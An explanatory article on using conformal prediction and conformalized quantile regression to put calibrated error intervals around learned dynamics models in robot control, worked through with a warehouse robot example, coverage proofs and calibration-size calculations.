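# Conformal and quantile methods for measuring the uncertainty of learned dynamics models in control

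## What is a learned dynamics model, and why must a controller know its error?

A learned dynamics model is a function, fitted to recorded data, that predicts how a physical system will respond to a command. Controllers for robots, vehicles and chemical reactors use these models to plan, but every model has some error. Conformal prediction and quantile regression are statistical methods for measuring that error. Together they use a record of past errors to construct an interval around the next prediction, with a stated probability that the true outcome falls inside. Unlike most older methods, they do not assume that the errors follow the bell-shaped Gaussian curve.

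### A robot, a pillar and a plan

Suppose a wheeled robot has to drive past a pillar in a warehouse. Its state, x, is the list of numbers that describe it at one instant, namely its position, heading and speed. Its control input, u, is whatever the controller can set, such as the torque on each wheel. Time runs in steps numbered k. *Control of dynamical systems with neural networks* (Böttcher, 2025) writes the next state as a function f of the current state and input. A quadrotor needs a longer list. *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control* (2026) uses the quadrotor's position, orientation, linear velocity and angular velocity as the state, and one thrust and three torques as the four inputs.

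Nobody knows f exactly. Physics supplies an approximation, and Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, list what it tends to leave out in the case of a robot arm: contact with the surroundings, wrong values for moments of inertia and centres of mass, changes over time from mechanical stress. Engineers therefore fit a function to recorded states, inputs and next states, sometimes on top of a physics model, and write

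x(k+1) = f̂(x(k), u(k)),

where the hat marks an estimate. The equation holds only approximately. The amount by which it fails, the observed next state minus f̂(x(k), u(k)), is the residual.

The robot's controller uses model predictive control (MPC). At every step it searches for a short sequence of inputs that minimises an objective, such as travel time, while satisfying a constraint. Here the constraint is that the robot must stay at least half a metre from the pillar. The controller then applies the first input, measures the new state and plans again.

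A model's average error, even when measured accurately, is the wrong basis for a safety margin because it doesn't show how often large errors occur. Suppose tests put the average error at 1 cm, and the planner keeps 3 cm more than the required half metre. That average could come from an error of 0.5 cm in 95 steps out of 100 and 10.5 cm in the other 5, when a wheel slips. Any slip towards the pillar would then exceed the 3 cm margin. If half the slips go that way and the robot spends 20 steps alongside the pillar, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%, assuming the steps are independent.

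Optimisation brings the robot close to its limit, because the quickest way past the pillar runs along the edge of the permitted region. Luo and Ma (2022), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, tested tasks with this property; in one of them the goal is to swing a rod as far as possible without reaching 90 degrees. The search is also biased towards plans whose outcomes the model overestimates, because the planner compares many candidates and keeps the one with the best predicted outcome. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a slightly wrong model "can become dangerously wrong when optimized against". Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, call this model exploitation and measure it by the gap between a plan's return in the model and its lower return in reality.

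Moore, Lee and Chen (2026) note in *Learning Legged MPC with Smooth Neural Surrogates* that lowering a network's prediction error does not guarantee better control. The controller needs to know the size of the large errors, not just the average, and preferably where they occur.

### Randomness and ignorance

Residuals have two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the system. For example, the same input from the same state moves a robot a little differently each time because the floor is uneven. Epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge about the system. If the robot has never driven on wet concrete, its model's predictions there are guesses. Frauenknecht and colleagues follow the usual account, in which aleatoric uncertainty remains however much data is collected, while epistemic uncertainty vanishes as the data grow without limit.

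The usual distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is too simple. What counts as irreducible noise depends on the model (*Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, 2026). Wheel slip appears random when a model receives only position and speed, but may become predictable once the state includes the dampness of the floor. More data also does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty, as Young (2026) proves with a small construction in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. All the training data come from one region, where outcomes are fair coin flips, while a hidden bit fixes the outcome in a second region. One observation from the second region reveals the bit, but no amount of data from the first does. Similarly, a million laps on dry concrete may leave the robot's behaviour on wet concrete as uncertain as before. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes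 further and argues that researchers use the two terms for too many distinct quantities.

An error can cause a collision with the pillar whatever its source, and conformal methods use the whole residual without separating the sources. The source matters when deciding how to respond to a wide interval. If the interval is wide because the model lacks data from certain conditions, collecting that data can shrink it. If the width reflects real unevenness in the floor, the remedy is to drive more slowly or stay further from the pillar.

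### Three Gaussian defaults

Engineers could estimate the uncertainty of f̂ long before conformal prediction was used in control. Three methods are common defaults, and in their usual form all three rely on the Gaussian distribution, in which about 68% of outcomes lie within one standard deviation σ of the mean and 95% within 1.96σ.

A mean-variance network has two outputs for each state and input: a mean μ, which serves as the prediction, and a standard deviation σ. Training maximises the probability of the recorded next states y under a Gaussian with that mean and spread, which in one dimension amounts to minimising (y − μ)²/(2σ²) + log σ. The first term penalises a σ too small for the error, and the second a σ that is too large. The 95% interval is μ ± 1.96σ, and its width can change from state to state, which is a real strength. The method assumes, though, that outcomes at each state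 and input are Gaussian. They usually are not, and so, as Angelopoulos and Bates (2022), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, observe, σ need not be reliable even with infinite data. Implementation can spoil it as well. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, examined the released code of RWM-U, a learned simulator for a four-legged robot. Its loss is the squared error of a random sample from the predicted Gaussian. The expected value of that loss is (μ − y)² + σ², which is smallest at σ = 0, and the σ in the released model was less than a thousandth of the actual one-step error. (RWM-U reports this σ and does not use it in training its policies.)

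An ensemble is a set of M networks that start from different random weights and often train on different resamples of the data. Their average f̄ is the prediction, and their disagreement, (1/M) Σ ‖f̂ₘ − f̄‖², measures uncertainty. Many control systems make every member a mean-variance network, so that the members' own σ covers aleatoric uncertainty and their disagreement covers epistemic uncertainty. Using disagreement this way assumes that the networks differ from one another about as much as they differ from the truth. Nothing enforces this, since five networks with the same error do not disagree at all. Young proves that disagreement reflects the training procedure: in one regime it falls to zero while real uncertainty remains, and in another it equals leftover noise from the random starting weights, at a scale fixed by a training setting.

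In Singh's measurements on RWM-U, one σ of ensemble disagreement contained the truth 16% of the time one step ahead and 4.6% of the time over 100 steps, instead of the expected 68%. Disagreement still ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 at 100 steps, so it helped identify where the model errs but was a poor guide to the size of the errors. This is partly due to the design, in which the five ensemble members share most of their parameters. In models that Singh trained, the mean squared error one step ahead was 7.6 times what the spread implied when members shared a core, and 2.6 times when the five networks were fully separate. All of these results come from one robot with one gait, and the comparison of designs uses only four test trajectories.

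A Gaussian process treats the unknown function itself as random. The engineer chooses a kernel, a formula for how strongly the function's values at two inputs should resemble each other, and Bayes' rule then gives a Gaussian prediction at any new input z, where z stands for a state and control input together. Its mean and variance are

mean = kᵀ(K + σ_w²I)⁻¹Y
variance = k(z, z) − kᵀ(K + σ_w²I)⁻¹k.

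Here K holds the kernel's values between all pairs of recorded inputs, k its values between the recorded inputs and z, Y the recorded outputs, σ_w² the variance of the noise and I the identity matrix. Intervals widen away from the data, as they should, and Scampicchio and colleagues credit the method with excellent accuracy even from few data. The method assumes that the noise is independent, Gaussian and equally strong everywhere, and that the true function resembles draws from the chosen prior. The interval widths rely on these assumptions because Y does not appear in the variance formula. The observed outcomes influence the width only through a few settings of the kernel and the noise level. Otherwise, the width depends on where the data lie, regardless of how large the errors there turn out to be.

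### How real errors break the stated probability

Legged robots are the clearest example of heavy tails. Moore and colleagues found that a Cauchy distribution fit the one-step residuals of a learned quadruped model better than a Gaussian did, and they link the large errors to feet striking the ground. The Cauchy curve is also bell-shaped, but its tails are so heavy that it has no finite variance. If we fit a Gaussian to the middle of a Cauchy distribution by the standard robust rule, which sets σ to 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation, the Gaussian's 95% interval contains only 79% of outcomes. Its ±3σ interval misses 14%, when it should miss 0.3%. Widening every interval by the same factor does not help much, because the shape is still wrong. After Singh rescaled RWM-U's spread so that the ±1σ interval contained roughly the right share of outcomes at 100 steps, the ±2σ interval contained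 84%, compared with 95% for a Gaussian.

When errors are skewed, a Gaussian interval can miss too many outcomes on one side. For example, a robot braking towards a wall on a slick floor occasionally overshoots badly but never stops far short. If its stopping error follows an exponential distribution shifted to have mean zero, 2.8% of stops overshoot the upper end of a 99% Gaussian interval, instead of the intended 0.5%.

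An average error can hide large differences between states. Suppose the errors are Gaussian with σ = 1 cm on carpet and 3 cm on tile, and half the driving is on each. A nominal 95% interval based on the pooled σ of 2.2 cm holds practically always on carpet but 86% of the time on tile.

Checking the errors beforehand would have exposed such trouble only if they came from data the model was not trained on. *Proprioceptive-only State Estimation for Legged Robots with Set-Coverage Measurements of Learned Dynamics* (Kulkarni, Poulakakis and Huang, 2026) trains a network on a single 108-second run of a quadruped. The network estimates the robot's velocity from its joint sensors rather than predicting a next state, but the statistical issue is the same. Its errors were close to Gaussian on the training run but clearly not Gaussian on a different run, especially in the forward direction.

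### Quantiles, intervals and coverage

The alternative is to count errors instead of assuming they follow a bell curve. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) defines the τ-quantile of a random quantity Z, for a probability τ, as the smallest value z for which the probability that Z ≤ z is at least τ. If the 0.9-quantile of the robot's position error is 4 cm, then at least nine errors in ten are 4 cm or less, whatever the shape of their distribution. Conformal prediction estimates such a quantile from errors on data kept out of training, with a small correction for the limited number of errors.

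A prediction interval is a set of values meant to contain the true outcome with a stated probability. In several dimensions it becomes a prediction region, such as a disc of radius 4 cm around the predicted position. The miscoverage level α is the allowed probability that the outcome falls outside the interval, so the target is 1 − α. Coverage is the probability, or in a test the observed fraction, that the interval contains the outcome. An interval is calibrated when its coverage matches its target. Luo and Ma use a stricter definition, calling a dynamics model calibrated only if its predicted region contains the true next state for every state and input. Their safety argument assumes such a model.

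An interval must hold as often as stated and be narrow enough for a controller to use. Coverage alone is easy to achieve. A procedure that randomly returns the whole warehouse nine times in ten and the empty set once has exactly 90% coverage but gives no information about the robot. Width matters because the planner has to keep the entire region clear of the pillar. If the region fills the aisle, the planner has no permitted plan and the robot can't move. *HopCast* (2025) describes both failures in planning with learned models, where badly calibrated uncertainty leads to action sequences that are too optimistic or too conservative.

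*Safety-Critical Control under Uncertainty via Adaptive Conformal Quantile Prediction Intervals* (2026) argues that an interval symmetric about the prediction can be needlessly cautious and so harm control. For the braking robot, a symmetric interval includes large undershoots that never happen. Conformal prediction guarantees coverage for any model, but Angelopoulos and Bates stress that the usefulness of the result depends mainly on how the errors are scored.

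### Origins

Quantile regression and conformal prediction developed separately. Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett introduced quantile regression, which fits a model to a chosen quantile of the outcome instead of its mean, in econometrics in 1978. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Glenn Shafer and colleagues developed conformal prediction from the late 1990s; Angelopoulos and Bates credit its basic coverage theorem to Vovk, Gammerman and Craig Saunders. Control researchers began using conformal prediction in about 2022. In 2023 a paper at the IEEE Conference on Decision and Control applied a weighted form, in which some past errors count for more than others, to learned models inside MPC. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) discusses that line of work among its predecessors. By 2024 Lindemann and colleagues had surveyed the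 literature for control engineers.

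## How does calibration data turn past errors into an interval with guaranteed coverage?

Split conformal prediction, the most widely used form of the method, sorts a list of errors and selects one near the top.

Take a system whose state is a single number x, with the learned model

x̂(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k)

and the limit x ≤ 2.0. The number might be the warehouse robot's sideways drift from the middle of its lane, in some convenient unit. Without any input, the model predicts that the drift grows by a fifth at every step. The controller therefore has to keep steering back, and it needs to know how close to 2.0 it can safely plan.

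### The procedure

1. Fit the model to one part of the recorded data, then freeze it.
2. Set aside K transitions that played no part in the fitting. Each consists of a state, an input and the next state that followed. Together they form the calibration set.
3. Score each transition by how badly the model missed it. The simplest nonconformity score is the absolute residual, R = |x(k+1) − x̂(k+1)|.
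4. Sort the K scores and take the p-th smallest, where p = ⌈(K+1)(1−α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score C.
5. For a new state and input, return the interval from x̂(k+1) − C to x̂(k+1) + C.

Suppose the robot has 19 calibration errors and α = 0.1. Then p = ⌈20 × 0.9⌉ = 18. If the four largest errors are 0.08, 0.09, 0.10 and 0.14, the 18th smallest is 0.10, and the interval is the prediction ± 0.10. From x = 1.5 with u = 0, the model predicts 1.80, and the interval runs from 1.70 to 1.90, which is within the limit. With u = 0.15, the prediction of 1.95 is also within the limit, but the interval extends past it to 2.05.

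Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced this split form in 2002. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) proves its guarantee for any score function fixed before calibration. *Scalable Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Control via Koopman Operators* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2026) applies the general theory to a dynamics model by treating the pair of state and control input as the features and the next state as the target.

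A flexible network's errors are usually smaller on its training data than on new data, so a quantile of the training errors would be too low. For this reason, *Efficient Quantification of Time-Series Prediction Error* (2025) excludes all residuals on a network's training data from the calibration set.

### Why the next error is covered

The proof uses only the ranks of the errors. Let R₀ be the error the model is about to make, and suppose for now that no two of the K+1 errors are equal. If the errors are exchangeable, R₀ is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to K+1, so each rank has probability 1/(K+1). The probability that R₀ is among the p smallest errors is therefore p/(K+1). *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) states the result in this form. Since p is at least (K+1)(1−α), this probability is at least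 1 − α.

The argument ranks all K+1 errors, but the procedure chooses C from only the K calibration errors, because R₀ is still unknown. Even so, R₀ ≤ C exactly when R₀ is among the p smallest of all K+1 errors. If R₀ is among them, at most p − 1 calibration errors lie below it, so C, the p-th smallest calibration error, lies above it. Otherwise, at least p calibration errors lie below R₀, and C is one of them. The new state therefore lies inside the interval exactly when R₀ has rank p or lower. In the example, 18 of the 20 possible ranks meet this condition, so coverage is exactly 90%.

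This argument holds however inaccurate the model is and whatever distribution the errors follow, but the calculation must count the new error along with the old ones. With ten calibration errors, taking the ninth smallest as the 90% point would give coverage of 9/11, or 82%. The correct choice is p = ⌈11 × 0.9⌉ = 10, the largest of the ten, which gives coverage of 10/11, or 91%.

Rounding up raises p by less than one, so for continuous scores, which have no ties, the coverage is also less than 1 − α + 1/(K+1). Angelopoulos and colleagues credit this bound to *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (Lei, G'Sell and colleagues, 2016). With 999 errors, the coverage exceeds 1 − α by less than 0.1 percentage points. Ties can raise the coverage further. If the robot's position sensor rounds to the nearest 5 cm, many errors will be equal, and an interval that includes one of them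 includes them all. The upper bound doesn't limit the interval's width, so a poor model still gets a wide interval, though one no wider than its errors require.

### What exchangeability requires

Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are some dependent data. Suppose the floor is damp to some unknown degree. A technician records the 19 calibration transitions on one morning, each from a fresh start, and the new transition follows under the same conditions. The 20 errors are not independent, because the dampness affects all of them. But every ordering of them is equally likely, so the rank argument still holds.

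Exchangeability fails if the new transition comes from a drier afternoon than the log. Shuffling the log before splitting it does not help, because that makes the calibration errors exchangeable only with the rest of the log, not with errors on tomorrow's floor. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (Marques and Berenson, 2026) gives an equivalent example for cars, in which the calibration data must include some driving on ice to be informative about icy roads. The model does not need to have been trained on ice, because its errors there will appear in the calibration set and widen the interval.

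Engineers can also break exchangeability by using the calibration set to choose between models. If they keep whichever of two trained models has the lower calibration error, that model's calibration errors tend to be smaller than its future errors. The coverage guarantee then no longer holds, which is the subject of an exercise in the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues. Choosing the model on a third data set avoids the problem.

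Another difficulty is that errors at consecutive steps of a run are not independent, because a gust or a wheel slip affects several steps in a row. *Koopman-Corrected DeePC with Conformal Safety Certificates for Transient Frequency Control* (2026) therefore calculates one score per run. This avoids treating overlapping stretches of a run as independent samples, but each calibration point then requires an entire run.

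### How many errors are enough?

The threshold C exists only if p is no larger than K. Since K is a whole number, ⌈(K+1)(1−α)⌉ ≤ K holds exactly when (K+1)(1−α) ≤ K, and rearranging gives

K ≥ (1−α)/α.

Coverage of 90% requires at least 9 calibration errors, 99% requires 99, and 99.9% requires 999. The frequency-control paper gives this requirement as n ≥ 1/ε − 1, where n is the number of runs and ε is the miscoverage level.

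With too few errors for the requested coverage, the procedure returns an infinite interval. Suppose the engineer wants 99% coverage from the 19 errors above. Then p = ⌈20 × 0.99⌉ = 20, and there is no 20th error. An interval extending to the largest recorded error, 0.14, covers only 95%, because the next error has a 1 in 20 chance of being larger than all 19. How far past 0.14 the next error might go depends on the tail of the distribution, and 19 errors provide almost no information about the tail. Only an infinite interval guarantees 99% coverage for every possible tail. A Gaussian fitted to the same 19 errors would give a finite 99% interval, but the extension past 0.14 would come from the Gaussian assumption rather than the data.

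An interval built from the minimum number of errors can still be unstable. With exactly 9 errors and a 90% target, p = 9, so the largest error alone sets the width, and one bad wheel slip among the nine could double it.

### An average over calibration sets

The guaranteed 90% coverage is an average over random draws of both the calibration set and the next transition, so checking it requires redrawing both. Lindemann and colleagues ran such a check in a simulation of a robot that receives noisy readings of two target locations. They drew a new calibration set and a new test case 500 times, with a target of 95%, and observed coverage of 96.3%, 94.7% and 95.7% for calibration sets of 100, 500 and 1,000. With 500 repetitions, chance alone moves the result by about one percentage point, so all three results are consistent with the theory.

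A robot's engineers collect one calibration set, compute one C from it and use that C at every step for months. The long-run coverage of the resulting interval is a fixed number, which may be above or below 90%.

For independent errors with a continuous distribution, this number varies across calibration sets according to a Beta distribution with parameters p and K + 1 − p. Replacing each error with the probability that a new error will be no larger turns the errors into independent uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, and turns C into the coverage of its own interval. The coverage is therefore the p-th smallest of K uniform random numbers, which has this Beta distribution. When (K+1)(1−α) is a whole number, its mean is 1 − α and its variance is α(1−α)/(K+2). For K = 99 and α = 0.1, the distribution is Beta(90, 10), with mean 0.90 and standard deviation 0.03.

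| Calibration errors K | Distribution of coverage | Standard deviation | Chance that coverage is below 90% | Chance that it is below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Beta(18, 2) | 0.065 | 42% | 20% |
| 99 | Beta(90, 10) | 0.030 | 46% | 6% |
| 999 | Beta(900, 100) | 0.009 | 49% | under 0.01% |

The interval of ± 0.10 in the running example has a one in five chance of covering less than 85% of future steps, even though its procedure has a valid 90% guarantee. With more calibration data, coverage falls below 90% about as often, and slightly more often in the table, but by a smaller amount. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration points for most purposes, because coverage at a 90% target then typically lies between 88% and 92%.

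Engineers can't always get that many calibration cases. When a fast learned model replaces a slow simulation, for example of stress in an aircraft, designers want a separate error estimate for each part, and some parts have only a few simulated cases. In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) argue that a guarantee that holds on average over hypothetical calibration sets is then much less relevant, and they propose a guarantee for the single set in hand.

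A manufacturer that calibrates each of 10,000 robots separately can reasonably rely on marginal coverage, because the average coverage across its fleet will be close to the stated figure. The owner of one robot has more reason to worry about how much coverage varies from one calibration set to another.

### A guarantee for one calibration set

Calibration-conditional coverage is the stronger property that the owner needs. It involves a second probability β, the allowed chance of drawing a misleading calibration set. With probability at least 1 − β over the draw of the calibration set, the resulting interval must cover at least 1 − α of future outcomes. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, showed that split conformal prediction can provide this if it aims slightly higher. The engineer replaces the level 1 − α by

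1 − α + √(ln(1/β)/(2K))

and otherwise follows the same steps. The extra term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far the average of K bounded random quantities strays from its expected value.

With K = 1,000, α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the extra term is √(2.996/2000) = 0.039, which raises the level from 0.90 to 0.939. The engineer therefore uses the 940th smallest error instead of the 901st. With K = 99, the term is 0.123, so the level exceeds 1 and the interval is infinite. For the same α and β, a finite interval requires about 170 errors.

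Much of this conservatism comes from Hoeffding's inequality rather than the problem itself. Vovk also gives an exact rule based on the binomial distribution, which selects the smallest p for which the chance of coverage below 1 − α is at most β. With 1,000 errors, it selects the 916th smallest. With 99 errors, it selects the 95th, while the Hoeffding formula gave no finite interval. The gap widens for rare failures. To have 95% confidence of 99% coverage, the Hoeffding formula needs more than 15,000 calibration errors, while the exact rule needs 299. The Hoeffding formula is easier to use in further proofs, but there is little reason to calibrate a robot with it when a few lines of code can evaluate the exact rule. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) turns the exact approach into a small-sample procedure for yes-or-no classification, which finds the least conservative threshold that meets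 a requested α and β.

The 19 errors in the running example are too few even under the exact rule. An interval that extends to the largest of them has a probability of 0.9¹⁹, or 13.5%, of covering less than 90%, which exceeds the allowed 5%. For α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, the rule requires at least 29 errors.

This kind of guarantee also requires independent errors, whereas marginal coverage needs only exchangeable ones. In the damp floor example, if all the calibration errors share one unknown level of dampness, collecting more of them that morning gives no information about other mornings, and the sample quantile need not approach the true one. Lindemann and colleagues use marginal coverage throughout their survey of control methods and note that readers can substitute the corrected level in every algorithm. Most control papers also use marginal coverage, so their "90%" is usually an average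 over calibration sets.

### Full conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction sets aside part of the data for calibration, while full conformal prediction, the original method, uses all the data for both training and calibration. To decide whether a candidate next state belongs in the region, the full method adds it to the data set, retrains the model, scores every data point including the candidate, and keeps the candidate if its score is not among the highest. It repeats this for every candidate. Because the candidate is used in training like every other point, the scores are exchangeable when the candidate is the true outcome, and the rank argument applies again. Lei and colleagues compared the two forms and described the choice as a trade-off between interval length and computation. For a learned dynamics model, the split form is the practical choice because it needs only one trained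 model and one stored number. A predictive controller may evaluate hundreds of input sequences several times a second, and full conformal prediction would have to retrain a network for every possible outcome of each sequence.

Feldman and colleagues found an exception while trying to recognise states in which a quadcopter was about to fail. They had at most a few dozen failures, flagged by a person, so it was hard to set any aside. They scored each state by its distance to the nearest recorded failure and proved that, for this score, a single threshold computed in advance gives the full conformal answer. No such shortcut is available for neural networks in general.

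Full conformal prediction also lacks an automatic guarantee for the one data set in hand. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct an artificial score for which about a fraction α of data sets produce regions that never contain the outcome, even though average coverage across data sets still meets the target. *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (2026) recounts that Liang and Barber recovered a guarantee by assuming that the training algorithm is stable, which roughly means that one data point has little influence on the result. The split form does not need this assumption.

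### Choosing a score

The absolute residual treats overshoots and undershoots alike, but the limit x ≤ 2.0 only bounds x from above. Using the signed residual x(k+1) − x̂(k+1) as the score gives an upper bound with 90% coverage, but no lower bound. If both sides matter and the errors are skewed, the engineer can calibrate each side separately at α/2. The running example has just enough data for this, because a 5% miss rate on each side requires K ≥ 0.95/0.05 = 19.

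Most systems have several state variables, so the score must reduce a vector of errors e to one number. The proof works for any such reduction, but the choice affects the shape and size of the region, which consists of all next states whose score would be at most C.

The Euclidean norm ‖e‖ produces a ball around the prediction. *Conformal Koopman for Embedded Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness* (2026) uses a norm this way for a model that represents nonlinear dynamics as linear ones in a transformed state. A ball suits a constraint on distance, such as staying half a metre from a pillar, but works poorly when the error's components have different units. If a robot's position errors are around 0.02 m and its speed errors around 0.2 m/s, the speed errors determine almost all of the norm. A radius of 0.4 might then be right for speed, but it would also allow position errors of 0.4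 m, twenty times their usual size.

Taking the maximum over coordinates, with each error divided by a typical size sᵢ, solves this. The score is

R = max(|e₁|/s₁, …, |eₙ|/sₙ),

and the region is a box that extends C·sᵢ either way in coordinate i. The sizes sᵢ must come from training data or another separate set. Because C comes from the worst coordinate of each transition, all the coordinates lie within their bounds together with probability at least 1 − α. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a version with a different lower and upper bound for each coordinate. The alternative is to calibrate every coordinate separately and correct for the number of them. *A Unified Comparative Study with Generalized Conformity Scores for Multi-Output Conformal Regression* (2025) notes that such separate intervals miss the dependence between coordinates. The single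 maximum takes some account of that dependence when it sets C, since errors that tend to occur together need less total allowance, although the region is still a box.

When errors in different coordinates are strongly correlated, balls and boxes both include areas where outcomes almost never fall. Bounding the Mahalanobis distance √(eᵀΣ⁻¹e), where e is the error vector and Σ is an estimate of the errors' covariance matrix, gives a tilted ellipsoid instead. Marques and Berenson take Σ from an approximate Gaussian model and use calibration to set the ellipsoid's size. For two Gaussian errors of equal variance and correlation 0.9, the 90% disc has about 2.6 times the area of the 90% ellipse.

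An ellipsoid still fits poorly if the errors form separate clusters, as when a wheel either grips or slips. *A Kernel Nonconformity Score for Multivariate Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out that the ellipsoid must then grow across the empty space between clusters to maintain its coverage, and proposes a score whose regions adapt to where the errors lie. But a planner must also be able to check a region quickly against obstacles and limits, which often favours a slightly oversized ball or box.

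## What does quantile regression add, and why does it need correcting?

The interval in the running example extends 0.10 on either side of the prediction, whatever the state and input. Few real systems suit a single fixed width. The earlier robot has Gaussian errors with σ = 1 cm on carpet and 3 cm on tile, and does half its driving on each. With plenty of calibration data, a 90% conformal interval based on absolute residuals is ± 3.85 cm on both floors. Intervals matched to each floor would be ± 1.64 cm on carpet and ± 4.93 cm on tile, about 15% narrower on average, and the robot could pass much closer to obstacles on carpet. Quantile regression learns such varying intervals from data, but on its own it doesn't guarantee their coverage, so they need a conformal correction.

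### The pinball loss

A network trained on squared error learns the mean outcome. To make it learn the τ-quantile instead, the engineer changes the loss. For an outcome y and a candidate value q, the pinball loss is

τ(y − q) if y > q,
(1 − τ)(q − y) if y ≤ q.

With τ = 0.95, an outcome one unit above q adds 0.95 to the loss, while an outcome one unit below adds 0.05. Because the loss penalizes outcomes above q 19 times as heavily as those the same distance below, minimizing it places q high enough that few outcomes lie above it.

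The derivative gives the exact number. Let F(q) be the probability that the outcome is at most q, and suppose F is continuous. Raising q slightly lowers the loss at rate τ for each outcome above q and increases it at rate 1 − τ for each outcome below. The average loss therefore changes at the rate

−τ(1 − F(q)) + (1 − τ)F(q) = F(q) − τ.

The slope of the average loss is negative while F(q) is below τ and positive once F(q) exceeds τ, so the loss is smallest where F(q) = τ. That point is the τ-quantile, whatever the shape of the distribution. For τ = 0.5, the loss is half the absolute error and its average is smallest at the median, which is why Angelopoulos and Bates present quantile regression as a generalisation of fitting by absolute error.

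In a dynamics model, q is a function of the state and input. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, training minimizes the loss separately at each state and input, so q outputs the quantile of the next state given that state and input.

### Two quantile outputs

For a target coverage of 1 − α, the network needs outputs at levels α/2 and 1 − α/2, for example 5% and 95%. In *Conformalized Quantile Regression*, Romano, Patterson and Candès (2019) let the two outputs share most of the network's parameters, which takes less computation than training two networks. Control engineers often add a third output at 50% and use it as the prediction.

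The predicted quantiles can also describe the error of a simpler model. *Quantile-Based Command-Reserve MPC for Current-Command Gimbal Pointing* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a gimbal, a motorised mount that keeps a camera or sensor on target. A formula fitted to recorded data predicts the acceleration of each of the gimbal's two axes. A recurrent network then takes the last 48 measurements and predicts the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles of the formula's error for each axis at each of 15 future steps.

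The lower and upper quantiles can lie at different distances from the median. For the braking robot that sometimes overshoots and never stops far short, the upper quantile can be far above the median while the lower one is just beneath it. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Digital Twins*, tested this on a cubic curve with skewed, exponentially distributed noise. Quantile regression followed the skew, but a Gaussian process, an ensemble and two other neural methods, which all assume a normal distribution, did not. The comparison somewhat favors quantile regression because, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, several of the rival intervals included uncertainty about the curve but not the scatter of outcomes around it.

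### Why raw quantiles can miss

The derivation above minimises the loss averaged over the true distribution. Training instead minimises the average over a finite record, which a flexible network can overfit. In the extreme case, both outputs match every recorded next state exactly. The training loss and the interval widths at the recorded points are then zero, but almost every new outcome falls outside its interval. Networks in practice don't go this far, but any overfitting in the same direction makes the intervals too narrow.

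Estimates of extreme quantiles also depend on very few data points. Of 1,000 recorded transitions, about 50 lie above the true 95% quantile, spread across all the recorded states and inputs. If 100 of the transitions were on tile, about five of them determine the upper quantile there. The upper end of a 99% interval is the 99.5% quantile, and the expected number of tile transitions above it is only 0.5.

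Finally, nothing in the loss prevents the lower output from exceeding the upper one, which leaves an empty interval at that state and input. Romano and colleagues found such crossings rare for levels as far apart as 5% and 95%. A repair step that removed them narrowed the raw intervals by about 5% and left coverage nearly unchanged. Alaa, Hussain and Sontag (2023), in *Conformalized Unconditional Quantile Regression*, avoid the problem by constructing nested intervals and using calibration data to choose the narrowest one that covers often enough.

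For some models, and under certain regularity conditions, the estimated quantiles provably converge to the true ones as the amount of data grows without limit. This does not guarantee correct coverage for an engineer working with a fixed log. Romano and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which quantile networks with a 95% target had coverage ranging from 95% to well below 50%, depending on the training settings.

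### Conformalized quantile regression

Conformalized quantile regression (CQR) keeps the quantile network and corrects it with a calibration set. The engineer trains the network on one part of the data, freezes it, and gives each of the K calibration transitions the score

R = max(lower − y, y − upper),

where y is the observed next state and lower and upper are the network's two outputs for that transition. The correction C is the p-th smallest score, with p = ⌈(K+1)(1−α)⌉ as before. For a new state and input, the interval runs from lower − C to upper + C.

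Suppose the network predicts an interval from 1.0 to 1.4. An outcome of 1.45 is 0.05 above the interval, so it scores 0.05. An outcome of 1.30 is inside the interval, 0.10 from the nearer end, so it scores −0.10. With 19 calibration transitions and α = 0.1, the correction C is the 18th smallest score. If that score is 0.05, the corrected interval is 0.95 to 1.45.

If the 18th smallest score is −0.03, then 18 of the 19 outcomes fell at least 0.03 inside their raw intervals. The network's intervals were too wide, and the corrected interval shrinks to 1.03–1.37. Absolute residuals can't produce a negative correction because they are never below zero. With a correction of −0.03, any raw interval narrower than 0.06 becomes empty. The outcome is then certain to fall outside it, so a controller needs a rule for that case.

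The engineer froze the network before calibration, which also fixed the score, so the usual conformal guarantee applies. If the transitions are exchangeable, coverage is at least 1 − α, however badly the network fits.

The correction C is a single number for all states and inputs. If the network's intervals are too narrow on tile and too wide on carpet, one value of C cannot fix both, and coverage is right only on average. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee exact coverage at every state and input unless its intervals are trivially wide.

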